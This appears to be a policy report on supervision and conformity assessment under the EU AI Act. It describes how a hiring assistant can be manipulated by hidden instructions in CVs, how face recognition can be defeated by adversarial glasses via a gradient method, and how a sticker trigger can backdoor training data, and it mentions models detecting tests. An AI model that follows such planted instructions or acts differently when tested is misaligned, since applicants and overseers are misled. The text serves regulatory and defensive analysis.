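The evidence is less scattered when one company makes both the model and the hiring tool. Article 75 then makes the AI Office, rather than the national market surveillance authority, responsible for supervision. The 2026 amendment extended this to systems whose model comes from another company in the same group, so a developer can't avoid the AI Office by selling the tool through a subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model.

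National authorities keep several kinds of system even if the same group made the model:

- systems related to products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- the administration of justice

For a hiring tool, this changes only supervision after launch. The AI Office already enforces the rules on the model, so if a hidden sentence caused the tool to give a wrong result, one authority could examine both the tool and the model's evaluation results and decide where the fault lay.

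Articles 75a to 75c, as set out in the European Union's amending regulation, allow the AI Office to order a company to give it access to a system and explain it, inspect the company's premises in the EU and appoint outside experts. The Office can also make a company's promises binding, impose fines and add periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It must publish its decisions on non-compliance, which would give employers information they rarely get from a CE marking.

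Employers that use the tool remain under national supervision unless they belong to the developer's corporate group. A national authority that suspects a fault in the product can ask the AI Office to act, but it must give well-founded reasons, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. If a faulty tool handles 100 vacancies a month, it could rank applicants for 400 jobs before the national authority gets an answer.

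The Commission was still working on the procedural rules in November 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the draft but asks for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information. This protection would help outside testers and customers who discover an attack, since they may depend on the company they report.

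The recruitment assistant's provider is independent of the model's developer, so a national authority supervises the assistant while the AI Office supervises the model. The national authority can request the developer's technical file under Article 53. If the developer doesn't supply information needed for an investigation, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access under Article 75(3). An inspector investigating a complaint could therefore read evaluation results that the provider had requested without success before launch.

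## What a notified body examines, and what access it has

A notified body sees a provider's test results before the product goes on sale, while market surveillance authorities normally see them only afterwards. It can also refuse the certificate the provider needs. Annex VII, in Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, sets out how a notified body decides.

The recruitment assistant never goes through this procedure, so the example here is a different imaginary product, a face recognition system that alerts casino staff when someone on the casino's list of excluded gamblers walks in. Because it identifies people at a distance, it is a biometric system under Annex III, and without cited standards its provider must use a notified body. The likely attackers are excluded gamblers, who might wear glasses printed with a pattern designed to make the software misidentify them. Suppose the provider printed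 three such patterns from research papers, had 20 people wear each one, and found that the system missed the wearer once in 60 attempts.

| Step in Annex VII | Does anyone attack the system? | What the provider has to satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Applications (points 3.1 and 4.2) | No. The provider hands over its own results. | The list of required documents |
| Audit of the quality system (3.2) | No. Auditors check that test procedures exist. | Article 17 |
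| Examination of the documentation (4.3) | No. Examiners read the provider's results. | Articles 9 to 15 |
| Access to datasets (4.3) | Not normally, but examiners can look for poisoned data. | Mainly Articles 10 and 15 |
| Further evidence and tests (4.4) | Yes, if the body finds the provider's attack tests inadequate. | "Appropriate" resistance, as the body judges it |
| Access to the model (4.5) | Possibly, by the body, using the model's parameters. | The same |
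| Certificate (4.6) | No. | Articles 9 to 15 |

### The applications and the audit

The provider submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the product. The first lists every AI system that the quality management system covers and includes the technical documentation for each. In both, the provider must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. This rule stops a provider from applying to several notified bodies at once and keeping the most lenient result. The provider can still apply to another notified body after a refusal, but Article 45 requires notified bodies to inform each other of the certificates they refuse.

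Auditors then compare the quality system with Article 17. At the casino supplier, they would look for a written procedure for security tests, a person responsible for it and a dated report on the glasses. A company that follows EN 18286 has a presumption of conformity for most of this, so it could easily pass the audit even if any printed pattern defeats its product.

When a notified body examines the technical documentation, someone outside the company has to form an opinion on the product itself for the first time. The documentation may contain little detail. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, can describe their product on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The form saves a small company a good deal of writing, but an examiner may have to ask how the provider chose its three patterns.

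### Access to the datasets

Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the notified body gets full access to the data the provider used for training, validation and testing. It can access the data remotely, which matters for face photographs because they should not be copied unnecessarily.

With access to the data, an examiner can check whether people in the test photographs also appear in the training photographs, an overlap that would make the system look more accurate than it is. The examiner can also count how many older women or dark-skinned men the collection contains. Searching the labels might reveal an attack in which someone added photographs of many different people wearing the same small sticker, all labelled with one name. A model trained on those photographs could learn to give that name to anyone wearing the sticker. Ordinary tests would miss this because the model would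 behave normally the rest of the time.

A provider that builds on another company's model can give the notified body access only to its own data. Annex VII does not oblige the model's developer to show the body anything. The body can apply pressure mainly by refusing the certificate, which hurts the provider more than the developer.

### When the body has to run its own tests

Under point 4.4, the body may require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This duty is the strongest provision on attack testing in the procedure. But it arises only when the body is dissatisfied, so an examiner who finds one miss in 60 attempts convincing doesn't have to attack the system. The Act also doesn't define "adequate".

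A more sceptical examiner would notice that the 60 attempts used only three attack patterns, all designed against other companies' software. The result shows little about how the product would handle a fourth pattern designed against it. The examiner could require the provider to commission such an attack, or have the notified body's own staff design and run it. The provider might object, because Article 34 requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens, but the article also requires them to keep the rigour needed for compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could judge the product's resistance to attack without trying at least one attack designed against it.

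Assessors have few ready-made procedures. Jacobs and colleagues mention capAI, a conformity assessment procedure that Floridi and others proposed in 2022, but it is based on an earlier draft of the Act. Notified bodies also have no official pass mark, so two of them could run the same attack on the same system, get the same result and reach opposite decisions, each with a reasoned explanation.

### What testers can learn from queries

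A tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs can still find out how often the casino system misses people in poor light, whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, and whether a known pattern fools it. Finding the most damaging new pattern is much easier with access to the model's parameters.

The software compares the face at the door with each photograph on the list and calculates a similarity score, s. It raises an alert if s is above a set limit. An excluded gambler wants to lower s while changing the image as little as possible. Suppose the attack may change each value in the image by at most a small amount ε. The largest possible reduction in s is then approximately

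ε × (|∂s/∂x₁| + |∂s/∂x₂| + … + |∂s/∂xₙ|)

where each derivative measures how strongly the score reacts to one value. The sign of the derivative shows whether to make that value lighter or darker. For glasses, the tester includes only the values that the frame covers.

A tester who has the model's parameters can compute all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass. Otherwise, the tester can estimate them by changing one input value at a time and observing the score. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so a single step of the attack on the whole image would take 37,633 queries, including one for the unchanged image. Better search methods need far fewer, but the search slows down again if the system shows only "alert" or "no alert", because each query then gives the tester less information.

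With the parameters, an assessor can also compare the file it examined with the one the provider ships, to check that they are the same model. Studying the model's internal activity may give clues to a hidden trigger such as the sticker, but can't rule one out. In a language model, it may also show that the model has detected a test, which a tester reading only the answers could miss.

Skilled testers can partly make up for a lack of access to a model's parameters. In experiments by Nasr and colleagues, for example, human participants outdid an automated search. Knowing how a defence works also helps, and a notified body should be able to learn that from the technical documentation alone, but it needs testers with enough time and imagination to use the knowledge.

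Full access to the model doesn't replace tests of the finished product either. A pattern that works in the calculation may fail when someone wears it printed on glasses and walks past a camera at an angle. The product may also have a separate check for suspicious glasses that isn't in the model file.

### Access to the model as a last resort

Point 4.5 gives the body access to the trained model and its parameters only if this is necessary to assess conformity. The body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of verification, find them insufficient, and give reasons for its request. EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets still applies.

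Providers have good reasons to want these limits. A model's parameters may be the most valuable thing a provider owns, and each copy held by an assessor adds to the risk of a leak, which would help attackers as well as competitors.

A notified body may not be able to tell when its query tests are insufficient. If its testers try for a week and find no pattern that works, the system may be robust, or the testers may have lacked the information they needed. A strict reading of point 4.5 would require the body to prove that its tests were insufficient before it gets the access that could show this. A workable reading would let the body rely on the general limits of query testing, for example by explaining that no realistic number of queries would rule out a hidden trigger in a model that the provider downloaded from a public site.

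Under point 4.4, the body can also get much of the benefit of access to the parameters. It could require the provider to run an attack that uses them, with an examiner watching and choosing the target faces. The attack would run on the provider's own computers, so the parameters would stay there. Point 4.4 doesn't limit "further tests" to queries, and the conditions in point 4.5 apply to access by the body, not to tests by the provider. This doesn't work if the provider rents its model, because then the provider doesn't have the parameters either.

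### The certificate

If the system conforms, the body issues a Union technical documentation assessment certificate. The certificate names the provider, identifies the system, and gives the examination's conclusions and any conditions for validity. It lasts for a limited time, and the body checks the company after launch.

Annex VII requires the certificate and its annexes to contain all the information relevant to evaluating conformity, which ought to include the attacks attempted and how often they worked. But it doesn't list those items, so a notified body could write only that the system meets Article 15. The provider must upload a scanned copy of the certificate to the EU database, where the entry for a casino system is public, so buyers can read it. If the certificate described how much time the testers had, what they knew and how often they succeeded, a casino could use it to compare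 two products, but attackers would also get some idea of what the testers had not tried.

If the notified body refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and the provider can appeal. If the reason is unsuitable training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. Annex VII does not require retraining when a system fails an attack test, so the provider can add a filter for that attack, such as one that detects printed glasses, and apply again.

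### The same access for regulated products

Until the 2026 amendment, an outside assessor of a regulated product sometimes examined only half of what Annex VII covers. Jacobs and colleagues found that several of the standard procedures in EU product law don't require an audit of the quality system. The Commission proposed adding the audit, but its proposal also dropped the rules on datasets, further tests and model access. A notified body using a procedure limited to quality assurance could then have approved a company without testing its AI. Jacobs and colleagues argue that assessors need to test whether the system works, even if the company's procedures are good, and to audit those procedures, because a single test can't show how the company will deal with changes in the system's behaviour.

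The legislators adopted both, so in the final text of Article 43(3) the audit applies together with points 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 of Annex VII. The notified body for a surgical robot therefore has the same right as the one for the casino system to inspect datasets, demand tests and, as a last resort, examine the model itself. It also has the same freedom to decide what counts as enough.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

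A conformity assessment body applies for notification to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established, and must meet the conditions in Article 31. It must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its assessors may take part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The body must permanently have enough staff with experience of the relevant types of AI and data, and of the Act's requirements.

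The independence rules are sensible, but they shrink the already small pool of specialists in attacking AI systems, many of whom earn their living by advising the companies that build them. Under Article 33, a notified body can subcontract the work to a specialist laboratory and remains fully responsible for it. But the provider must agree to the subcontracting, so it could turn down the laboratory it thinks most likely to find faults.

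Notified bodies usually demonstrate their competence through accreditation. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of accreditation bodies recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for organisations that certify products, for work under Annex VII. It chose this over the standard for auditors of management systems because Annex VII also involves examining a product's documentation. The recommendation isn't binding. Jacobs and colleagues consider the requirements for assessors well suited to AI. They probably are suited to combining audits with product assessment, but an assessor can have experience in certifying products without ever having tried to make them fail.

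Once the authority is satisfied, it notifies the body to the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it proved its competence in another way.

### The codes in Annex XIV

Each notified body is designated to assess only certain kinds of system. The EU's amending regulation added Annex XIV, which lists the codes a body uses in its application to specify what it wants to assess.

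| Group | What the codes describe | Number of codes |
|---|---|---|
| AIP | The product law that applies, such as the one on toys or medical devices | 11 |
| AIB | Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition | 3 |
| AIH | The technology | 8 |

The casino system needs a notified body with the codes AIB 0201, for remote identification, and AIH 0204, for systems that process images and video. A body that knows only speech recognition should not be able to certify it. The technology codes are much more specific for older machine learning than for newer types. Structured data, audio, text and images each have their own code, while all generative AI shares one. AI agents fall into a residual code for "other emerging AI technologies". A body could qualify for generative AI through its work on image generators and then assess a language model that reads documents,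 which faces quite different attacks.

No code covers skill in adversarial testing, so the notifying authority has to examine this skill as part of general competence, if at all.

The list also has no code for hiring, credit or education, because no notified body assesses those uses. If the Commission used its power to extend outside assessment to hiring tools, it would presumably also have to add a code for them, which it can do by delegated act.

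### A shortcut for existing product-safety bodies

Organisations that already certify medical devices or lifts can reuse documents from their existing designation when they apply under the AI Act. Those designated under several product laws need to apply only once under the AI Act, and the result is valid for all of those laws. The amendment also provides for a single application covering both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law has set up such a procedure.

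Bodies already notified under product law can also assess high-risk AI in the products they cover before they are designated under the AI Act, if an authority checked their independence and competence against the relevant parts of Article 31 during that earlier notification. Those parts require staff with experience of the relevant types of AI, so a body assessed only for its work on pressure vessels and welding would have trouble meeting the condition.

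Article 43(3) requires bodies that use this power to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, but it sets no end date for the power. The amendment's recital 18 describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in late January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules for products begin to apply. On that reading, a body still waiting for its designation that summer would be unable to certify just when manufacturers needed it. The sounder reading is that a body that applies in time can keep certifying until the authority decides, since a recital can't add a limit that the article lacks. Manufacturers would still be wise to ask their notified body which reading its authority follows.

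### When the Commission orders the assessment

If the AI Office supervises a biometric system, such as an emotion recognition feature in a major video app, the provider applies to the Commission instead of to a notified body.

The notified body that carries out the tests then acts on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission can immediately take the work away if the body does it poorly. The provider pays the body but, as the provision is worded, doesn't choose it. Critics see the incentive to please a client as a weakness of private assessment, and this arrangement removes much of that incentive. If the casino supplier trained its own specialised model, it would choose its assessor as usual.

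### Whether there will be enough assessors

DEKRA and BSI announced accreditations in March 2026, but designation is a later step, so the announcements don't show how many bodies can issue certificates. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each may carry out, and a provider should check it for the codes it needs before planning a launch.

National authorities have been slow to prepare. In Germany, the law that made the network regulator the market surveillance authority for the Act took effect on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities. Designating assessors is a separate task, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, written before that law, explains that the authorities that already designate bodies under product laws were to do the same under the AI Act unless lawmakers decided otherwise. Using experienced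 authorities saves time, but it spreads decisions about AI skills across several offices. *TEAM NB says AI Act will challenge member states* (McCarty, 2025) reports that Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, has the same worry about the EU as a whole and called for a "well-coordinated approach" among the countries that oversee notified bodies.

Team-NB's concern about numbers is more serious. According to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025), it warned the Commission that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the Act. *EU AI Act Notified Bodies*, from the testing company Nemko Digital, also predicts a bottleneck and advises companies to prepare early, advice the company has a commercial interest in giving.

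Medical-device assessors seem less worried about skills. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper on AI in medical devices, states that notified bodies and manufacturers already have substantial expertise and that the difficulties are expected to be "of administrative and legal nature". This is plausible for clinical performance, which notified bodies have examined for years, but less convincing for deliberate attacks on a model, which require different specialists.

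The amount of work for notified bodies is also uncertain, because the EU is revising its medical device rules. TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. It also warned that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent tests could create new risks for patients, though its members earn money from such tests. The possible exemption gives medical-device bodies little reason to hire AI specialists for 2028, because their largest group of customers may no longer need them.

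A shortage of notified bodies would affect the quality of assessments as well as the waiting time. A fully booked body has less reason to be lenient, because losing a client matters less to it. But it also has less time for each assessment, and long tests, such as ten days of trying to fool a casino camera, are the easiest part to cut when no minimum is set.

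## Keeping the assessment valid after launch

A conformity assessment covers one version of a system, tested against the attacks its testers knew at the time. After launch, the provider will change the software and attackers will find new methods. The AI Act requires a new assessment when a change amounts to a substantial modification. New attacks on unchanged software fall under other duties, most of which let the provider decide how thoroughly to check for them.

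### When a change calls for a new assessment

A change made after launch is a substantial modification under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the essential requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current deployer keeps using the system.

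It is often hard to tell whether a change affects compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Article 3(23), which prevails over the recital, covers only changes that actually affect compliance. The difference matters less in practice, because a provider usually has to test the changed system to find out whether the change has weakened its resistance to attack.

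*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the concept to EU product law. The paper belongs to a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others, supported or contributed to. Under the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a non-binding handbook on product rules, a modified product counts as new if the modification changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. Software updates that do not affect compliance count as maintenance. When a new assessment is necessary, the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. This saves a robot maker much work after a small repair, but saves the recruitment assistant's provider much less, because a new language model can change every score.

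### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the original assessment. Annex IV requires a detailed description of these changes and of the measures that will keep the system compliant, with signed test reports. The provider must also inform deployers of the changes through the instructions for use. Article 43(4) states this exception only for systems that continue to learn after launch. But the definition in Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes for every system, so a provider that retrains its software in-house should also be able to use the exception.

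Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan to "update the model from time to time" would cover almost any change without setting limits on it. An authority should reject it, because under Annex IV the provider must describe the expected performance as well as the change. A better plan for the recruitment assistant might allow retraining twice a year on the same kind of CVs. The provider would release a new version only if specialists, given the same time as before, found no attack that worked more often than in the original assessment.

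Each updated version has to be compared with the version originally assessed. If each version could be one percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates could raise the attack success rate from 5 to 15 per cent without any update exceeding the limit. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch such accumulated changes, but notes that they would add to the compliance burden. Tying the limit to the version first assessed is less burdensome and would catch many of the same changes.

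Medical-device regulators have more experience in judging which software changes are significant. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, which Schnurr recommends as a model, combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes. It was written only to help decide whether a device certified under older directives can keep its certificate during the move to the current regulation, so it provides little evidence of how well advance plans work.

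Schnurr also describes a hypothetical hospital where a company makes a planned update to its tool for scoring surgical patients' risk. The update recalibrates the tool and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The plan covers this change, so the tool probably needs no new assessment. But another company's ward alarm uses the score to set its thresholds, and it may now miss patients whose condition is getting worse, even though the alarm itself has not been changed.

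### Three changes to the recruitment assistant

**The model's developer releases a new version.** If the assistant switches to it automatically, the system changes without its provider doing anything. The definition of a substantial modification does not depend on who makes the change. In Schnurr's view, whether the switch counts as one depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. If it did not, and the new model handles hidden instructions in a clearly different way, the provider should assume it needs a new assessment.

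Safety behaviour can change between versions, and not always for the better. GPT-6 Astra refused far more requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but Franco found Claude Fable 5.1 less robust than Fable 5. The use of a different attacking model may partly explain Franco's result. Neither comparison involved CVs. Both are good reasons to retest after every update, but they are not enough to predict what the new tests will find.

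The provider should therefore ask the developer for a fixed version and for notice before that version is withdrawn. Replaying old CVs through a new version, without showing the scores to any employer, is a safer test than trying it on a tenth of real applications. Schnurr notes that a trial on real applications could count either as development or as deployment of a modified system, and the Act's exemption for research before launch excludes testing in real-world conditions.

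**The provider changes the instructions.** Correcting a spelling mistake is maintenance, but telling the assistant to open links to applicants' portfolios probably affects compliance, because it adds a function and gives attackers a new place to hide text. Schnurr's list of changes that may alter a system's risks includes revised instructions that unlock new capabilities, as well as reconfigured filters. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act can help decide such cases. Its criteria include whether an update opens up new ways to attack the product, or makes a known risk more likely or more harmful. By those criteria, even a short instruction to "follow any formatting requests in the CV" would be a serious change.

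Employers can also change the system. Schnurr finds it unclear whether adjusting scoring weights through the provider's own settings is a substantial modification. The provider can remove most of the doubt by testing the extreme settings before launch and documenting the range it allows. An employer that starts using the assistant to choose staff for promotion has changed the assistant's purpose and becomes the provider of the modified system. The original provider may never find out, because the Act does not appear to directly require the employer to tell it.

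**The provider retrains the model on new data.** Schnurr warns that seemingly routine retraining on the latest year's applications may shift performance across demographic groups. Retraining can also preserve a successful attack. If the provider trains on the assistant's own past scores, and some of the highest-scoring CVs contained hidden text, the new model may learn that such text deserves a high score. A new assessment is needed if the retraining was unplanned and affected compliance, but not if the provider planned it and the result stays within the limits of the plan.

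### A new attack on the same system

Suppose someone publishes a sentence that manipulates the assistant's score in 80 per cent of attempts. In the earlier estimate, three of 300 applicants per vacancy hid instructions and 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, which made 150 successes over 1,000 vacancies. If one of the three applicants for each vacancy switches to the new sentence, the expected number of successes per vacancy rises to 0.8 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, or 900 over 1,000 vacancies. The risk is six times as high, but Article 43(4) does not require a new assessment because the system has not changed.

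Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's lifecycle, so a system that met this requirement at launch can later fail it. Article 9 requires continuous risk management with regular reviews, but it sets no interval for them and requires testing "in any event" only before launch. Providers must state in their quality management system how often they will test, but they choose the frequency themselves.

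Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime, and to use the data to check continued compliance. Merely waiting for customers to complain would be unlikely to satisfy this requirement. But the article does not expressly require anyone to look for newly published attacks or test the system against them.

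In 2026 the legislators replaced a planned binding template, which would have listed what the monitoring plan had to contain, with guidance and a voluntary template. They argue in recital 41 of the amending regulation that this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. That is a fair point for a company with ten employees, but the binding template would also have been the most obvious place to require every provider to try new attacks on its own product.

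If the provider has reason to think that the system no longer conforms, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Trying the new sentence and seeing it work would give the provider such a reason. A provider could claim ignorance if it never tried the sentence, though wide publicity would make that claim hard to believe.

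Fixing a vulnerability changes the system, so under a strict reading of the rules, a provider could need a new assessment if it adds a filter but not if it leaves the product vulnerable. It is more sensible to treat a fix that restores the assessed level of protection as maintenance. Providers can reduce the uncertainty by including urgent security fixes, and the tests for them, in their plan of foreseen changes.

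### What monitoring can detect

Monitoring is good at finding frequent errors, such as a drop in accuracy when a new CV layout becomes popular, and it can also find known attack templates. A successful new attack is much harder to detect because it produces a plausible list, and the applicants who lose out rarely have grounds to complain. Statistics may not reveal it either. If three of 300 CVs each gain 40 points, the average rises by only 0.4 points, which could easily be hidden by normal variation between vacancies.

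A log entry may show that a file arrived at 10.14 and received 94 points, but it cannot show whether the applicant hid a sentence on purpose, used a template without knowing what it contained, or was simply a strong candidate. For hiring tools, Article 12 requires the log to help identify risks and support monitoring, but does not specify which data it must contain.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, where the log must include at least the input data "for which the search has led to a match". When an excluded gambler's printed glasses defeat the casino's face recognition system, there is no match, so the minimum log omits the image that an investigator would most want to see.

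A provider could also look for attacks by regularly submitting its own test CVs, containing the latest attacks, to the live product. It could score real CVs with and without their hidden text and examine large differences, although this would miss instructions in visible text. After someone publishes a new attack, the provider could search stored CVs for it, but by then the six-month minimum for keeping logs may have passed, and data protection law may have required the employer to delete rejected applications. The employer holds much of this evidence anyway.

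### Incident reports and market surveillance

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. They must report as soon as they establish a link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in the case of a death as soon as they suspect it. The Act also sets outer limits, counted from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

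| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Most manipulated CVs would not count as serious incidents. An applicant who loses an interview to a cheat is harmed, but the harm qualifies only if it involves, for example, a breach of discrimination law. Hundreds of successful attacks could therefore go unreported.

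When an incident does qualify, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system during the investigation in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A company that wants to fix a vulnerability quickly should keep a copy of the vulnerable version and send an initial report, which may be incomplete.

A market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk, even if no incident has occurred. It gets full access to the documentation and datasets it needs, and to the source code if other checks prove insufficient. If the system does not comply, the authority can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. Even if the provider shows that the system complies, Article 82 allows the authority to demand measures against the remaining risk. These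 powers are well suited to dealing with the newly published attack, but only if someone tells the authority about it.

### How long an assessment lasts

Under Article 44, a notified body's certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use, such as the casino system, and five for a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. The body can extend it after a reassessment. In the meantime, the body carries out periodic audits and may run additional tests, although Annex VII doesn't specify how often. If the system no longer meets the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

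The casino supplier must also tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate, so the supplier cannot decide on its own that a new face-matching model is a minor update.

Internal control produces no certificate, and the assessment has no expiry date. The recruitment assistant's provider decides for itself whether a change is substantial, at least until an authority disagrees. If the provider launches the assistant in January 2028 and considers every later change minor or foreseen, it could still be selling the assistant in 2038 based on the original assessment.

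### Systems launched before the rules apply

Some high-risk systems will have no initial assessment, because Article 111(2) exempts those launched before the high-risk rules take effect, until their design changes significantly. According to recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market.

This rule is workable for surgical robots that leave a factory one by one. It fits online software poorly because all customers may use a single copy that the provider updates every week, and it is unclear when that copy stops being the same model.

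The legislators also used a different term here, "significant changes in their designs", and didn't define it. Providers can't simply apply the definition of a substantial modification, because it depends on which changes were foreseen in the initial conformity assessment, and an exempt system hasn't had one. Replacing the language model behind a hiring tool would probably end the exemption, while correcting a typing error would not. It is unclear whether adding a filter against hidden text would end it, so a provider that wants to keep its exemption has a reason to put off improving its defences.

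Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts these systems from the whole Act apart from the prohibitions in Article 5. The provider of an exempt hiring tool would have no duty under the Act to monitor it, correct it or report incidents when someone publishes a new attack. Data protection and equality law would still apply, but a private employer could keep using the unchanged tool indefinitely.

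## How other certification schemes test against attackers

The AI Act lets a provider choose which attackers and attacks to test against and what counts as a pass. Banks, security chip makers and biometric sensor suppliers also face deliberate attackers, but their testing rules define those attackers much more precisely. Parts of those rules would also work for a product like the recruitment assistant.

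### Scoring an attack by what it costs

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, such as the chips in bank cards and passports. Under its evaluation handbook, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluator plays an attacker of a stated strength, looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The evaluator then scores a successful attack on five factors:

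- time, from 0 points for up to a day to 19 for more than six months
- expertise, from 0 for a layman to 6 for an expert and 8 for experts in several fields
- knowledge of the product, from 0 for public information to 11 for details that only a few individuals know
- opportunity, from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for an attack that needs at least a month of access or 100 samples
- equipment, from 0 for ordinary tools to 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment

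The sum is called the attack potential. The maker claims one of five levels, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the product fails if even one attack succeeds with an attack potential too low for that level.

| Level claimed | Attacker the product must resist | The product fails if an attack succeeds with |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | Basic | 9 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 13 points or fewer |
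| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 19 points or fewer |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 24 points or fewer |

The handbook gives the example of a terminal protected by a PIN of four to six different digits, with runs such as 7654 forbidden. If a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 runs. The terminal locks after the sixth wrong entry, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker who stops at five tries and waits for the reset can try 60 numbers an hour. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours. A layman can do this with no inside knowledge or special equipment. The attack scores 1 point, so the terminal would fail at every level.

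The maker of that terminal could truthfully have reported that it blocks 99.98 per cent of guesses. Unlike the points, a percentage does not show how little effort it takes an attacker to keep trying.

### Attacks that anyone can copy

The general table has no separate score for repeating an attack that someone else has already found. Smartcard evaluators need one, because a criminal may publish an attack script. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, evaluators give one score for finding an attack and another for repeating it, then add the two. They assume the finder shares everything with the next attacker. On this scale, a product needs at least 16 points to count as resistant to even a Basic attacker.

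Suppose an expert with an employer account spends three weeks working out a hidden sentence that manipulates the recruitment assistant. Neither table was made for language models, but both give an idea of how this attack would score.

| Factor | General table | Smartcard table, finding the attack | Smartcard table, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
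| Access | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 2 |

The assistant would score 10 points on the general table, just enough to pass the two lowest levels. On the smartcard table it gets 11, too few for any rating, because an applicant with a computer can paste the sentence into a CV in minutes. If the expert had needed two months and confidential design documents, the total would still be only 17, enough for the lowest rating.

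GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), slides from an industry group for secure devices, calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and raises the question of how to perform "software-only" evaluations. A smartcard attacker often has to get hold of each card, while an applicant can repeat an attack on a language model with only its text. A points table for language models should therefore give most of its weight to how hard an attack is to repeat.

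### What the EU's scheme adds

The EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria, the EUCC, is stricter than the AI Act in several ways. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), makers may not assess their own products. A testing laboratory evaluates the product, and a certification body independent of the laboratory reviews the result. The label shows the AVA_VAN level, so a buyer can tell how strong an attacker the product was tested against, which the CE marking on a hiring tool does not show.

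Certification at the two highest levels normally requires an agreed evaluation method for that type of product. Only smartcards and hardware with a protective casing, such as payment terminals, have one. This suggests starting AI certification at modest attacker levels and adding higher ones once testers have a method they trust.

A December 2025 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), covers products that haven't changed but face new threats. Under the AI Act, new threats alone don't trigger a new assessment. Under the amendment, a certification body can reassess such a product and must withdraw the certificate if the product fails. Several minor changes can also count as a major change, which requires a new evaluation, if together they significantly affect security.

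The EUCC also has rules for a product built on someone else's component, such as a payment application on another company's chip. The laboratory that evaluated the chip must share the relevant information with the laboratory that evaluates the finished product. The second laboratory can use the earlier work but must still test the combination. A similar rule for language models would greatly reduce how much the assistant's provider has to negotiate with the model's developer.

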